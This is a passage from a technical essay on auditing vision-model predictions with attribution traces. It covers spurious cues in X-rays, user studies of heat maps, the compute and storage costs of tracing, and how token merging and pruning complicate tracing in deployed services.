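Reporting these as three faults in the models would be a mistake, because much of the evidence for the label is bound to lie outside the box. A space bar is part of a keyboard, and a puck usually appears with hockey players. Kang and colleagues examined several hundred high-scoring images and attributed the scores to inconsistent boxes, accompanying objects such as people, very small targets and classes that look alike.

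Small objects also raise M-TSI for a purely statistical reason. If a trace's scores were random positive numbers and the box covered 10 of the 196 patches, the highest score would fall outside the box 95% of the time. An auditor should therefore shuffle each trace's scores among the patches many times and compare the real M-TSI with those of the shuffled traces.

Nobody has validated the index against images with a known spurious cue. As a partial check, Kang and colleagues added noise inside or outside the object in 4,375 images and measured which lowered the correct class's probability more. In 59.5% to 79.5% of images, depending on the model and the index, the noise test and the index agreed on whether the model relied more on the outside. Chance could explain much of this agreement, because two unrelated methods that each found that the model did not rely more on the outside in 80% of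 images would agree on 68% of all images.

### Whether people notice a cue they don't expect

In these successful cases, the researchers were experts looking for problems. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help someone who doesn't know what to look for. They trained models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs to depend on one of three planted cues (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background). They counted a model as dependent on a cue if adding it made the model assign more than 85% of other images to the class linked to that cue, and as clean if this figure was below 10% for every cue and class.

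They scored the similarity of maps on a scale where identical maps get 1 and unrelated images get close to 0. These are the results for the tag on the hand X-rays:

| Maps compared | Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Dependent model on tagged films, and an ideal map showing only the tag | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Clean model on tagged films, and the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Dependent and clean models, both on films without the tag | 0.37 | 0.75 |

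The most worrying result for an auditor is in the second row, where the clean model ignored the tag but its maps resembled the ideal map nearly as much as the dependent model's did. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it. None of the methods gave a reliable signal for the blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

The third row represents a reviewer who has only films without the tag. This is a harsh test, since no map can highlight a tag that isn't there. A random sample from a live service would normally include some tagged films, which would make the task somewhat easier. By the study's rule of thumb, 0.37 is a weak resemblance, so the gradient maps of the two models did differ. But an auditor rarely has a clean model for comparison, and a difference between the maps doesn't show what caused it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*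 (2022) proposes another way to measure whether explanations can reveal unknown cues, and according to its subtitle, some may be effective.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a user study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some received a warning about possible spurious cues. The table gives median ratings.

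| What participants received | Clean model, no warning | Dependent model, no warning | Clean model, warning | Dependent model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Only the TCAV group clearly rejected the dependent model, and only when given a warning. TCAV measures how strongly a prediction depends on a user-defined concept, so these participants had an answer to a specific question about the cue.

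The heat maps helped somewhat, since people who had them rated the dependent model a point lower than the clean one, while people who saw only predictions and had no warning gave both a 4. The influential training images seem to have made people doubt both models equally. Still, a median of 3 is the middle of the scale, and a hospital might well deploy a model with that rating. The participants were judging dog breeds, so the result may not carry over to radiologists reading X-rays. A larger user study by Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), which Adebayo and colleagues cite, found heat maps no more effective than showing people the most similar training images.

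In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), Saporta, Gui and colleagues tested how well seven heat map methods located ten common conditions, and all seven did worse than radiologists. For Grad-CAM, the gap was widest for small conditions with complex shapes, and its maps were more accurate when the model was more confident. Ridley, in *Solving the 'black box'*, quotes the team's view that such maps are not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions.

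A poor localisation score can mean that the map is wrong or that the model didn't use the lesion, so a map that misses a small nodule isn't yet a finding about the model. Maps that highlight medical devices need the same caution. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, the maps for correct COVID-19 predictions highlighted heart-monitor wires, tubes and annotations as well as the lower lungs. The study concludes from its maps that the model relied partly on shortcut features, but it also describes the highlighted devices and annotations as "possibly representing" such reliance. Maps alone support only the weaker claim that the model may have relied on these features.

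The disagreement over whether traces are good at finding spurious cues depends largely on what happens after somebody looks at the map. Lapuschkin and colleagues and DeGrave and colleagues could test their suspicions by editing the images and discard any that failed, whereas the participants in the user study had to judge from what they were given. Traces seem to be useful for suggesting tests to an investigator who can run them, but a poor basis for a reviewer's approval.

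### Why "where" does not say "what"

Even a perfectly faithful trace shows only which parts of an image a prediction depended on. Suppose exam software flags students for looking away from the screen, and its traces assign most of the credit to the patches covering the face. Those patches contain the direction of a student's gaze, but also her skin tone, expression, glasses and lighting, and a single score per patch can't separate them.

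Covering the face wouldn't help either, because it removes everything at once. The auditor has to vary one property at a time. She might film volunteers who keep their eyes on the screen, first with a desk lamp on and then with it off, so that every flag is a false alarm. The results might look like this:

| Volunteers | Flagged with the lamp on | Flagged with the lamp off |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter skin | 4% | 6% |
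| Darker skin | 5% | 21% |

Turning off the lamp adds 2 percentage points for one group and 16 for the other. The harm comes from the combination of skin tone and lighting, so a finding that mentions only one of them would not describe it well. The traces could look the same in all four combinations of group and lighting, highlighting the face each time.

The lamp is a proper intervention because the same people sit under both conditions. The comparison between groups is weaker because the volunteers with darker skin may also have had older webcams. Editing skin tone in software keeps the person and webcam the same but also changes the brightness and contrast of the face, which could be what the model responds to.

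Some cues have no useful location. Kauffmann and colleagues studied a simple detector of manufacturing defects that compares each product photograph with pictures of flawless products. Its pixel maps placed most of the credit on the actual defects and some on the background. They split the credit by spatial frequency (how fine the detail is) and found that the background credit came mostly from very fine detail. When they switched to a better resizing method, which smooths such detail away, the share of defects that the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%. An auditor who had only the pixel maps would have seen most of the credit on the defects and could have missed this problem.

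Researchers can also look for candidate properties inside the model. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used sparse autoencoders to break the internal vectors of three vision transformers into features, and people labelled about 6,600 of them. Early layers had features for colours, lines and positions in the image, while later layers had features for objects and their parts. One feature responded to the foreheads of many different animals.

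With such labels, an auditor could replace "the model used the face" with "the model used a feature that responds to dark patches", which is a much better hypothesis to test. But the labels are still interpretations. People found features in the middle layers harder to interpret, and a label based on the images that activate a feature most strongly may not fit images that activate it more weakly. The method also averages each feature over all tokens when it links features between layers, so an auditor learns more about which features mattered than about where in the image they mattered.

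### Wording the finding

A finding should state what the auditor changed, in which images, and what happened. For the invented figures above, it might read: "In 200 films from hospital A, covering the metal marker removed 32 of 80 alerts and created 2. Covering an equal area elsewhere removed 3 and created 3. We chose this test based on traces of 150 other films. We also tested the film's border and found no measurable effect."

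The next sentence should give the scope, which here is films from one hospital and one period, run through one version of the model. If this hospital supplies 10% of the service's films and all of its films show the marker, a net fall of 15 points at the hospital is a fall of 1.5 points across the service, assuming that the marker has no effect elsewhere. The report should include both figures, because the operator will prefer to quote the smaller one and the larger one describes the risk to the hospital's patients.

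Auditors should also be careful when reporting that they found nothing. Suppose reviewers read 150 randomly chosen traces and noticed no suspicious cues, but caught only 10 of the 20 cues planted to test them. The auditor shouldn't write that the model is free of spurious cues. If reviewers miss half of such cases, a cue could drive about 4% of predictions and still have a 5% chance of going unnoticed in all 150 traces. This estimate applies only to cues about as easy to spot as the planted ones.

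## Running tracing on a deployed service

Almost any tracing method will work for an audit of a few hundred films. A service that classifies 10 million images a day has fewer options, because it has to run a trace for each image and because the software that makes the service fast often discards the values that tracing needs.

### The compute budget

Nishankar and colleagues timed each method in their August 2026 benchmark. To trace 10 million predictions a day, a service would need enough GPUs running around the clock to equal the method's mean time in seconds multiplied by 10 million and divided by 86,400, the number of seconds in a day.

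| Method | Mean time per image | GPUs for 10 million images a day |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 26.5 ms | 3 |
| Attention rollout | 41 ms | 5 |
| AttnLRP | 57 ms | 7 |
| Integrated gradients | 480 ms | 56 |
| RISE | 670 ms | 78 |
| LIME | 1.5 s | 172 |
| Occlusion | 11 s | 1,270 |

At an assumed price of 3 dollars per GPU-hour, AttnLRP would cost about 500 dollars a day and occlusion about 91,000.

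These times come from one research set-up, using standard Python libraries on a single NVIDIA GPU. Most are averages over eight models, but rollout and AttnLRP were run only on ViT-B/16. Fixed overheads, such as launching each computation, probably account for much of the time, since SmoothGrad took 20.9 ms and a single plain gradient took 31.9 ms, even though SmoothGrad needs several gradients per image.

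A service that traces images in large batches could work much faster. If one GPU classifies 1,000 images a second, it would handle the day's 10 million in under three hours. A backward pass takes roughly twice as long as a forward pass, so a trace that needs one of each would take about 3 ms, and the day's traces would occupy one GPU for a little over eight hours. Covering 196 patches one at a time takes 197 runs per image, which would require 23 GPUs instead of 1,270, though the benchmark's version of occlusion probably moves its square in much smaller steps. An operator should therefore time the method on its own machines before ruling it out.

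Traffic is also uneven. If the busiest hour brings three times the average load, tracing every image immediately takes three times as many GPUs as the average load would require. Traces that can wait until night don't require the extra GPUs.

### What to store and what to recompute

A trace of ViT-B/16 has 196 scores, which take 392 bytes at 2 bytes each. The attention matrices are another matter. The model has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and every head has a matrix of 197 by 197 weights:

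$$12 \times 12 \times 197^2 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 11.2 \text{ MB per image}$$

| Item | Per image | Per day | Over six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace for one class | 392 bytes | 4 GB | 0.7 TB |
| 1,000 logits | 4 KB | 40 GB | 7 TB |
| Array of pixels that entered the model | 151 KB | 1.5 TB | 275 TB |
| Token vectors after every layer | 3.6 MB | 36 TB | 6,600 TB |
| All attention matrices | 11.2 MB | 112 TB | 20,500 TB |

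The operator should store the top three items and recompute the other two when needed. A replay regenerates the attention matrices from the image and the weights, so it makes little sense to pay to store 112 TB of them a day. The image is the only large item that can't be regenerated from anything else. Traces can be recomputed, but if a service deletes the images to save money, nobody can test the traces it kept.

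Storing traces for all 1,000 classes would take 3.9 TB a day, more than storing the pixels. Traces for the predicted class and the runner-up are usually enough, since an auditor who asks about another class can replay the image through the model.

### What fast serving removes

Fused attention routines, such as FlashAttention, are the fast routines that never store the attention weights. They rely on the fact that an attention output is a ratio of two sums:

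$$o = \frac{\sum_j e^{s_j} v_j}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Here $s_j$ is the raw attention score of token $j$ and $v_j$ its value. The routine works through the tokens a block at a time, adds each block to the two running sums and discards it. Suppose the lung, the marker and the class token have exponentials of 6, 2 and 2 and values of 2, 9 and 0. After a block with the lung and the marker, the sums are 6 × 2 + 2 × 9 = 30 and 8. The class token adds 0 and 2, so the output is 30/10 = 3. The lung's weight of 0.6 never existed as a stored number. (Real routines also subtract the largest score so far, which keeps the exponentials from growing too large.)

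Input × gradient and integrated gradients need only gradients, which a fused attention routine can supply if it includes a backward pass. AttnLRP can also be used with a fused routine. Its rules for attention amount to halving the gradient that reaches the values and quartering the gradients that reach the queries and keys, and software can do this outside the routine. Only methods that use the attention weights, such as rollout, still need a slower routine.

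Compiled models are a bigger obstacle. Before deployment, operators often convert a model into an optimised program that merges neighbouring layers and can only run forwards, so it can't compute gradients. They usually keep the original model as well, compute traces on it, and check that both versions give nearly the same logits on the image being audited. If they don't, the trace can't be relied on to explain the deployed model's decision. Methods that cover patches avoid this problem because they can run on the compiled program itself.

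Quantisation can break gradient-based tracing if the service rounds the values passed between layers, because the output then changes in steps. For example, if the model rounds to the nearest 0.1, both 0.37 and 0.38 become 0.4, so a small change has no effect and the true gradient is zero almost everywhere. Gradients still work if the service rounds only the weights, because the output still changes smoothly with the image. A common workaround for the first case is to ignore the rounding during the backward pass. This gives a usable trace, but of a smoothed model, and the audit report should state this.

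### Architectures for which a method has no rules

When a tracing method has no rule for a layer, returning a plausible map anyway is far worse than stopping with an error message, which does little harm. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem on five newer model designs. When the software lacked a rule and used the plain gradient instead, the total relevance deep in the network fell to exactly zero or grew several times too large, yet the maps still peaked on the object.

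Input × gradient scores can sum to zero because many layers divide their input by its own size, so doubling the input leaves the output unchanged. For example, if $f = x_1/(x_1 + x_2)$ and the inputs are 3 and 1, the output is 0.75. The gradients are 1/16 and −3/16, so the scores are 3/16 and −3/16, which sum to zero. If the method holds the denominator fixed at 4, the scores are 0.75 and 0, which sum to the output.

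*HiLRP* sorts the operations in these models into four kinds, each with its own rule: weighted sums, products of two quantities that both depend on the image, normalisations and gates, and rearrangements that move values without combining them. A new model built from these operations needs no new rules. On EfficientViT-B2, the peak of a HiLRP map landed on the object 97% of the time, while Grad-CAM's peak landed there less often than a random point, though this only measures localisation. HiLRP treats attention weights as fixed, which kept 82% of the relevance in the paper's own comparison, against 29% with AttnLRP's rule. Like DAVE, it assigns no relevance to a marker for drawing the model's attention towards another patch.

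A service using any LRP method can adopt one of the paper's checks by logging the total relevance divided by the logit with every trace. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues found that some models in timm, a popular library of image models, define their own normalisation layers, and that the special rule was not applied to these layers even though no error appeared. A routine software update could cause the same failure in a working service, and the logged ratio would drop to zero that day.

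### Tokens that the model drops

Attention compares every token with every other, so halving the number of tokens removes about three quarters of those comparisons. Kong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Token Reduction Should Go Beyond Efficiency in Generative Models*, use "token reduction" for any operation that shortens the sequence. Its main forms are pruning, which drops tokens, and merging, which combines them. Some services use both.

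If a service prunes the marker's token after layer 6, a trace still has to continue back through the first six layers, because attention in those layers may have copied the token's content into the lung token. It would be wrong to give the marker a score of zero just because its token was pruned.

Which tokens the model keeps also depends on the image, and no gradient passes through that choice. Suppose a model keeps the two highest-ranked of three tokens, the lung and the marker, which add 3 and 2 to the logit, and drops the shoulder. If the auditor covers the marker, the shoulder takes its place and adds 1, so the logit falls from 5 to 4, an effect of 1. If she instead forces the model to keep the same two positions, the logit falls to 3, an effect of 2. An auditor who wants to know what the service would have done without the marker needs the first figure, but a gradient method can only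 approximate the second.

### Merged tokens and the origin map

*Token Merging* (Bolya, Fu and colleagues, 2022) introduced ToMe, the best-known merging method. It works on existing models without retraining and doubled the speed of two large vision transformers while lowering accuracy by 0.2% to 0.3%. In each layer, ToMe splits the tokens into two sets, links every token in one set to the most similar token in the other, and averages the most similar pairs. With eight merges per layer, the 196 patch tokens of ViT-Base would shrink to 100 after the last layer.

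After that, token 87 no longer corresponds to a fixed square of the image. The auditor needs an origin map, which lists the patches behind each surviving token. Here is one for four patches that ToMe has merged into two tokens:

| Surviving token | Original patches | Weight of each patch |
|---|---|---|
| A | Upper lung, lower lung | 0.5, 0.5 |
| B | Shoulder, marker | 0.5, 0.5 |

Suppose, for simplicity, that each token is a single number. Both lung patches are 1, the shoulder is 2 and the marker is 6, so token A is 1 and token B is 4. If the logit is A + B = 5, a trace of the layers after the merge assigns a credit of 1 to A and 4 to B.

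How much of B's 4 belongs to the marker? The later layers can't settle this, because they receive only the average. Values of 4 and 4, or 8 and 0, would have produced the same token, the same logit and the same gradients. The auditor has to go back to the values before the merge *and* choose a rule for dividing the credit:

| Rule | Shoulder | Marker | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 2 | 2 | 4 |
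| Shares in proportion to what each patch put in | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Fall in the logit if the patch is absent before the merge | −2 | 2 | 0 |

The last row has a negative number because removing the shoulder leaves only the marker's 6, which raises the logit by 2. Input × gradient produces the middle row if it continues back through the averaging step. *HiLRP* uses a similar rule that counts only positive contributions, for models such as Swin that merge 2 by 2 blocks of tokens with learned weights. Its experiments don't cover ToMe. When the auditor has no good reason to prefer one rule, she can leave the credit undivided and report "shoulder and marker together: 4", with both patches outlined on the film.

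Software can also get the map wrong by copying a merged token's credit to each of its patches. *MaskMerge* (Balaji, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how segmentation models, which label every location in an image, restore the full grid at the end by giving each patch a copy of its merged token. Code that did the same with credit would put 4 on the shoulder and another 4 on the marker, making the total over the four patches 10, twice the logit.

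Balaji and colleagues also report that similarity-based methods often combine tokens from different cells in medical images of tissue, because neighbouring cells look so alike. For the same number of merges, an earlier method did this 5.7 times as often as MaskMerge, which uses rough outlines of the objects to keep them apart. If one cell looks cancerous and its neighbour doesn't, an auditor can't separate the two using a trace that ends at their shared token.

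### What else the origin map has to record

A list of patches takes little storage. MaskMerge stores an index list for each merged token, while ToMe uses a full table with a row and a column for every token. With 196 patches, one byte per patch is enough to identify the surviving token it was merged into, so the whole service needs 2 GB a day. The full table would take 384 GB a day at one byte per entry. Keeping a separate list for each of the 12 layers would take 24 GB a day.

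The stored map is useful for checking a replay, even though the replay repeats the merges. If two candidate pairs are almost equally similar, a tiny rounding difference can make the replay merge a different pair, and the logits may then differ by more than the rounding tolerance. Comparing the replay's map with the stored one immediately shows the cause.

The list isn't sufficient if the service does anything other than plain averaging. Kim, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Token Fusion*, describe three things that can happen to a matched pair:

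- The model averages the two vectors.
- The model keeps one and discards the other.
- The model averages them, then stretches the result to the length of the longer one.

Averaging (3, 0) and (0, 4) gives (1.5, 2), which has length 2.5. Stretching it to length 4 gives (2.4, 3.2), so each original vector has a weight of 0.8 instead of 0.5. If the model discards a vector, its patch has a weight of 0 from then on, so giving it half the credit would be a mistake.

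An auditor can't tell from the layer number whether tokens were discarded or merged. *Token Fusion* discards tokens in the early layers and averages them later, because the early layers of the models it studied responded less predictably to averaged tokens. In *Learned Thresholds Token Merging and Pruning for Vision Transformers* (2023), the model learned when to do each, and it mostly merged in the early layers and pruned in the last ones. These results conflict less than they appear to, since *Token Fusion* discards near-duplicates while the learned model prunes whatever tokens seem unimportant. But an auditor who assumed either pattern for an unfamiliar service could easily be wrong.

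Newer methods make the weights even less obvious. *ASAP* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) pools a group of background tokens into one, weighting each token by how far its pattern of information exchange is from that of the attention sink. This raised the throughput of DeiT-Base by 48%, while accuracy fell only from 81.80% to 81.68%. If a group contained two tokens, at distances of 0.1 and 0.9 from the sink, their weights would be 0.31 and 0.69. A hospital's marker on a plain black border could plausibly end up in such a group, and dividing credit equally would then spread the marker's credit thinly over the border.

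### Evidence on traces of models with fewer tokens

Few experiments show how token reduction affects a trace. The most relevant is by Wyatt, Willoughby and colleagues (2026), in *Token Pruning Needs a Protected Sink Token*. They ran eight models on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and randomly removed about 90% of the patch tokens, either before the first layer or after 3, 6 or 9 layers. They did this 1,000 times for each image and depth. A token's score was the average probability of the original class when the token was kept, minus the average when it was removed.

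In seven of the eight models, the ranking of tokens was similar at every depth, with average rank correlations between 0.75 and 0.91. An auditor therefore has some reason to expect a trace of these models to highlight much the same regions whether the service prunes early or late. Keeping only the top quarter of tokens, ranked by their scores at the input, preserved the prediction of DINOv3 (the successor to DINOv2) in about 98% of images at any depth. But DINOv3 also coped well when the researchers kept a random quarter, so the 98% figure is weaker evidence for the ranking than it looks.

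The exception was SigLIP 2, an encoder trained on images with captions, whose correlation averaged 0.28. It has no class token or registers and stores information about the whole image in a few patch tokens, which random pruning usually removes. When Wyatt and colleagues pruned after six layers, 8.7% of runs kept the original prediction. Protecting five of the 441 tokens raised this to 11.7% when the five were random and to 36.6% when they were the five with the longest vectors. Protecting the five with the longest vectors also moved the scores from the background to the object.

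This matters for many vision-language models because they use SigLIP encoders. If the service prunes storage tokens, the prediction may change for reasons unrelated to the patches those tokens came from. If the auditor removes them only in her test, she damages the model she is testing, and her trace doesn't describe the deployed one.

The experiment used random pruning rather than any of the pruning methods that services run, and left merging to future work. The researchers also used the same random selections at every depth, which they acknowledge makes the correlations best-case estimates. Until somebody tests traces under ToMe or ASAP, the cautious course is to trace the model with its token reduction switched on, as it runs in service. If the tracing software can't do that, the auditor can switch the reduction off and report how often the prediction changes, since a small loss in average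 accuracy doesn't guarantee that any particular prediction stays the same.

Running 1,000 removals takes about as much computation as 47 ordinary runs, because the first six layers run only once per image and the remaining layers process a tenth of the tokens for each removal. But after six layers, the tokens have mixed information from different parts of the image, so each score corresponds only loosely to one square of the image.

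### Which predictions to trace

Even if an operator can afford to trace every prediction, reading one day's 10 million traces at one minute each would take about 167,000 reviewer hours. The table gives the GPU time for four tracing policies, using the benchmark's 57 ms for AttnLRP and assuming 10,000 contested or low-confidence cases a day.

| Policy | GPU time per day | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
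| Every prediction | 159 hours | Anything that depends on a different method, class or baseline from the one fixed in advance |
| A random 1% | 1.6 hours | Most individual complaints, and cues that are rare or confined to small sites |
| Contested or low-confidence cases | 10 minutes | Confident errors, and errors that nobody reports |
| Only after an incident | Almost none | Every problem that hasn't yet caused an incident |

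Tracing only low-confidence predictions, which seem the most doubtful, can miss those that depend on spurious cues, because such cues often make a model *more* confident. The film with the marker scored 0.90 for pneumonia and would have scored 0.35 without it, so a rule that traced scores near the threshold of 0.60 would have skipped the film. Selecting cases by complaint introduces a different bias. The student knows that the exam software flagged her, but a patient whose pneumonia the classifier missed may never find out that there was anything to contest.

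Tracing only after an incident takes the least compute, and the operator can do it by replaying the prediction if the image still exists. But the investigator then has nothing to compare the trace with. If the marker gets 20% of the credit on the film in question, she can't tell whether this is unusual for the hospital until she has traced a few hundred ordinary films from the same period, which the operator must also have kept.

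A random sample gives the auditor that comparison. But a flat 1% would include only two films a day from a clinic that sends 200, so each site needs a minimum, such as 50 traces a day. The operator also shouldn't know in advance which predictions the auditor will select, or it could run a better model on those. She can draw the sample after the predictions are logged.

A sensible arrangement is to record every prediction, trace a random sample from each site and every contested case, and keep enough images to investigate an incident. The two kinds of trace mustn't go into one average without weights. Suppose the service traces all 10,000 contested cases and 1% of the other 9,990,000, and that the trace highlights a marker in 4,000 of the contested cases and in 1,998 of the 99,900 sampled ones. Pooling them suggests that the marker stands out in 5.5% of predictions. But each sampled case represents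 100 others, so the correct estimate is

$$\frac{4{,}000 + 100 \times 1{,}998}{10{,}000{,}000} \approx 2.0\%$$

### Watching for changes over time

Hospitals often learn only weeks later whether a patient had pneumonia, so monitoring error rates catches problems late. Traces don't need labels, so a monitor can record how much of the credit falls on the lungs, the corners of the film and tokens with no location for each site every week, and compare the figures with those of earlier weeks.

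When the live traces change, the operator first needs to find out whether the films or the software changed. To do this, the operator can keep a fixed set of, say, 500 films and trace them again every night. If the traces of this set change too, the cause is a new model, a new library or a new setting for token reduction. If they stay the same, the incoming films are different, perhaps because a hospital has bought a new scanner or started using larger markers.

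Modest samples can detect small shifts. If the corners get 8% of the credit on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between films, a weekly sample of 1,000 has a standard error of 0.32 points. A rise to 9.5% the next week is more than three times the standard error of the difference, so it is probably real. But a monitor that tracks 20 regions at 50 hospitals makes 1,000 comparisons a week. At the usual 5% significance level, it would raise about 50 false alarms a week, and operators would soon ignore it. Requiring a shift to recur in the following week's sample removes most of these false alarms.

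The choice of measure matters as well. SageMaker Clarify, a commercial tool from Amazon, compares the ranking of features in live data with the ranking in a reference set:

$$\text{NDCG} = \frac{\sum_i a(f'_i)/\log_2(i+1)}{\sum_i a(f_i)/\log_2(i+1)}$$

Here $f_i$ is the feature ranked $i$-th in the reference set, $f'_i$ the one ranked $i$-th in the live data, and $a$ a feature's credit in the reference set. The tool raises an alert when the score drops below 0.90. Suppose an operator applied this to regions of a film, with reference credits of 0.60 for the lungs, 0.25 for the rest of the body and 0.15 for the corners. Then the corners double to 0.30 and overtake the rest of the body. The score is

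$$\frac{0.60 + 0.15/1.585 + 0.25/2}{0.60 + 0.25/1.585 + 0.15/2} \approx 0.98$$

so there is no alert, although the model may now depend on the marker twice as much. A direct comparison of the corners' share would have caught it.

Even a good monitor detects only changes. If the classifier has relied on the marker since it was deployed, the weekly figures will be steady and the monitor will not reveal the problem.

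### How organisations have used explanations

Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed people at organisations that used or planned to use explanations. Most deployments served engineers debugging their models, and few served the people the models affected. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, found that data scientists tended to over-trust and misuse two popular explanation tools.

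Later evidence doesn't suggest that use became much more systematic. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) found that popular methods often gave conflicting explanations of the same prediction, and that practitioners often resolved the conflict with ad hoc rules of thumb. These studies cover machine learning in general, so they don't show how many vision services now trace their predictions, or how well.

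An engineer who is debugging loses little by choosing whichever map looks most informative, because the next experiment will show whether the hunch was right. The resulting archive will consist mostly of failures, traced with whatever method seemed helpful at the time. An auditor can search it for suspected cues, but needs a fresh random sample to estimate how common those cues are.
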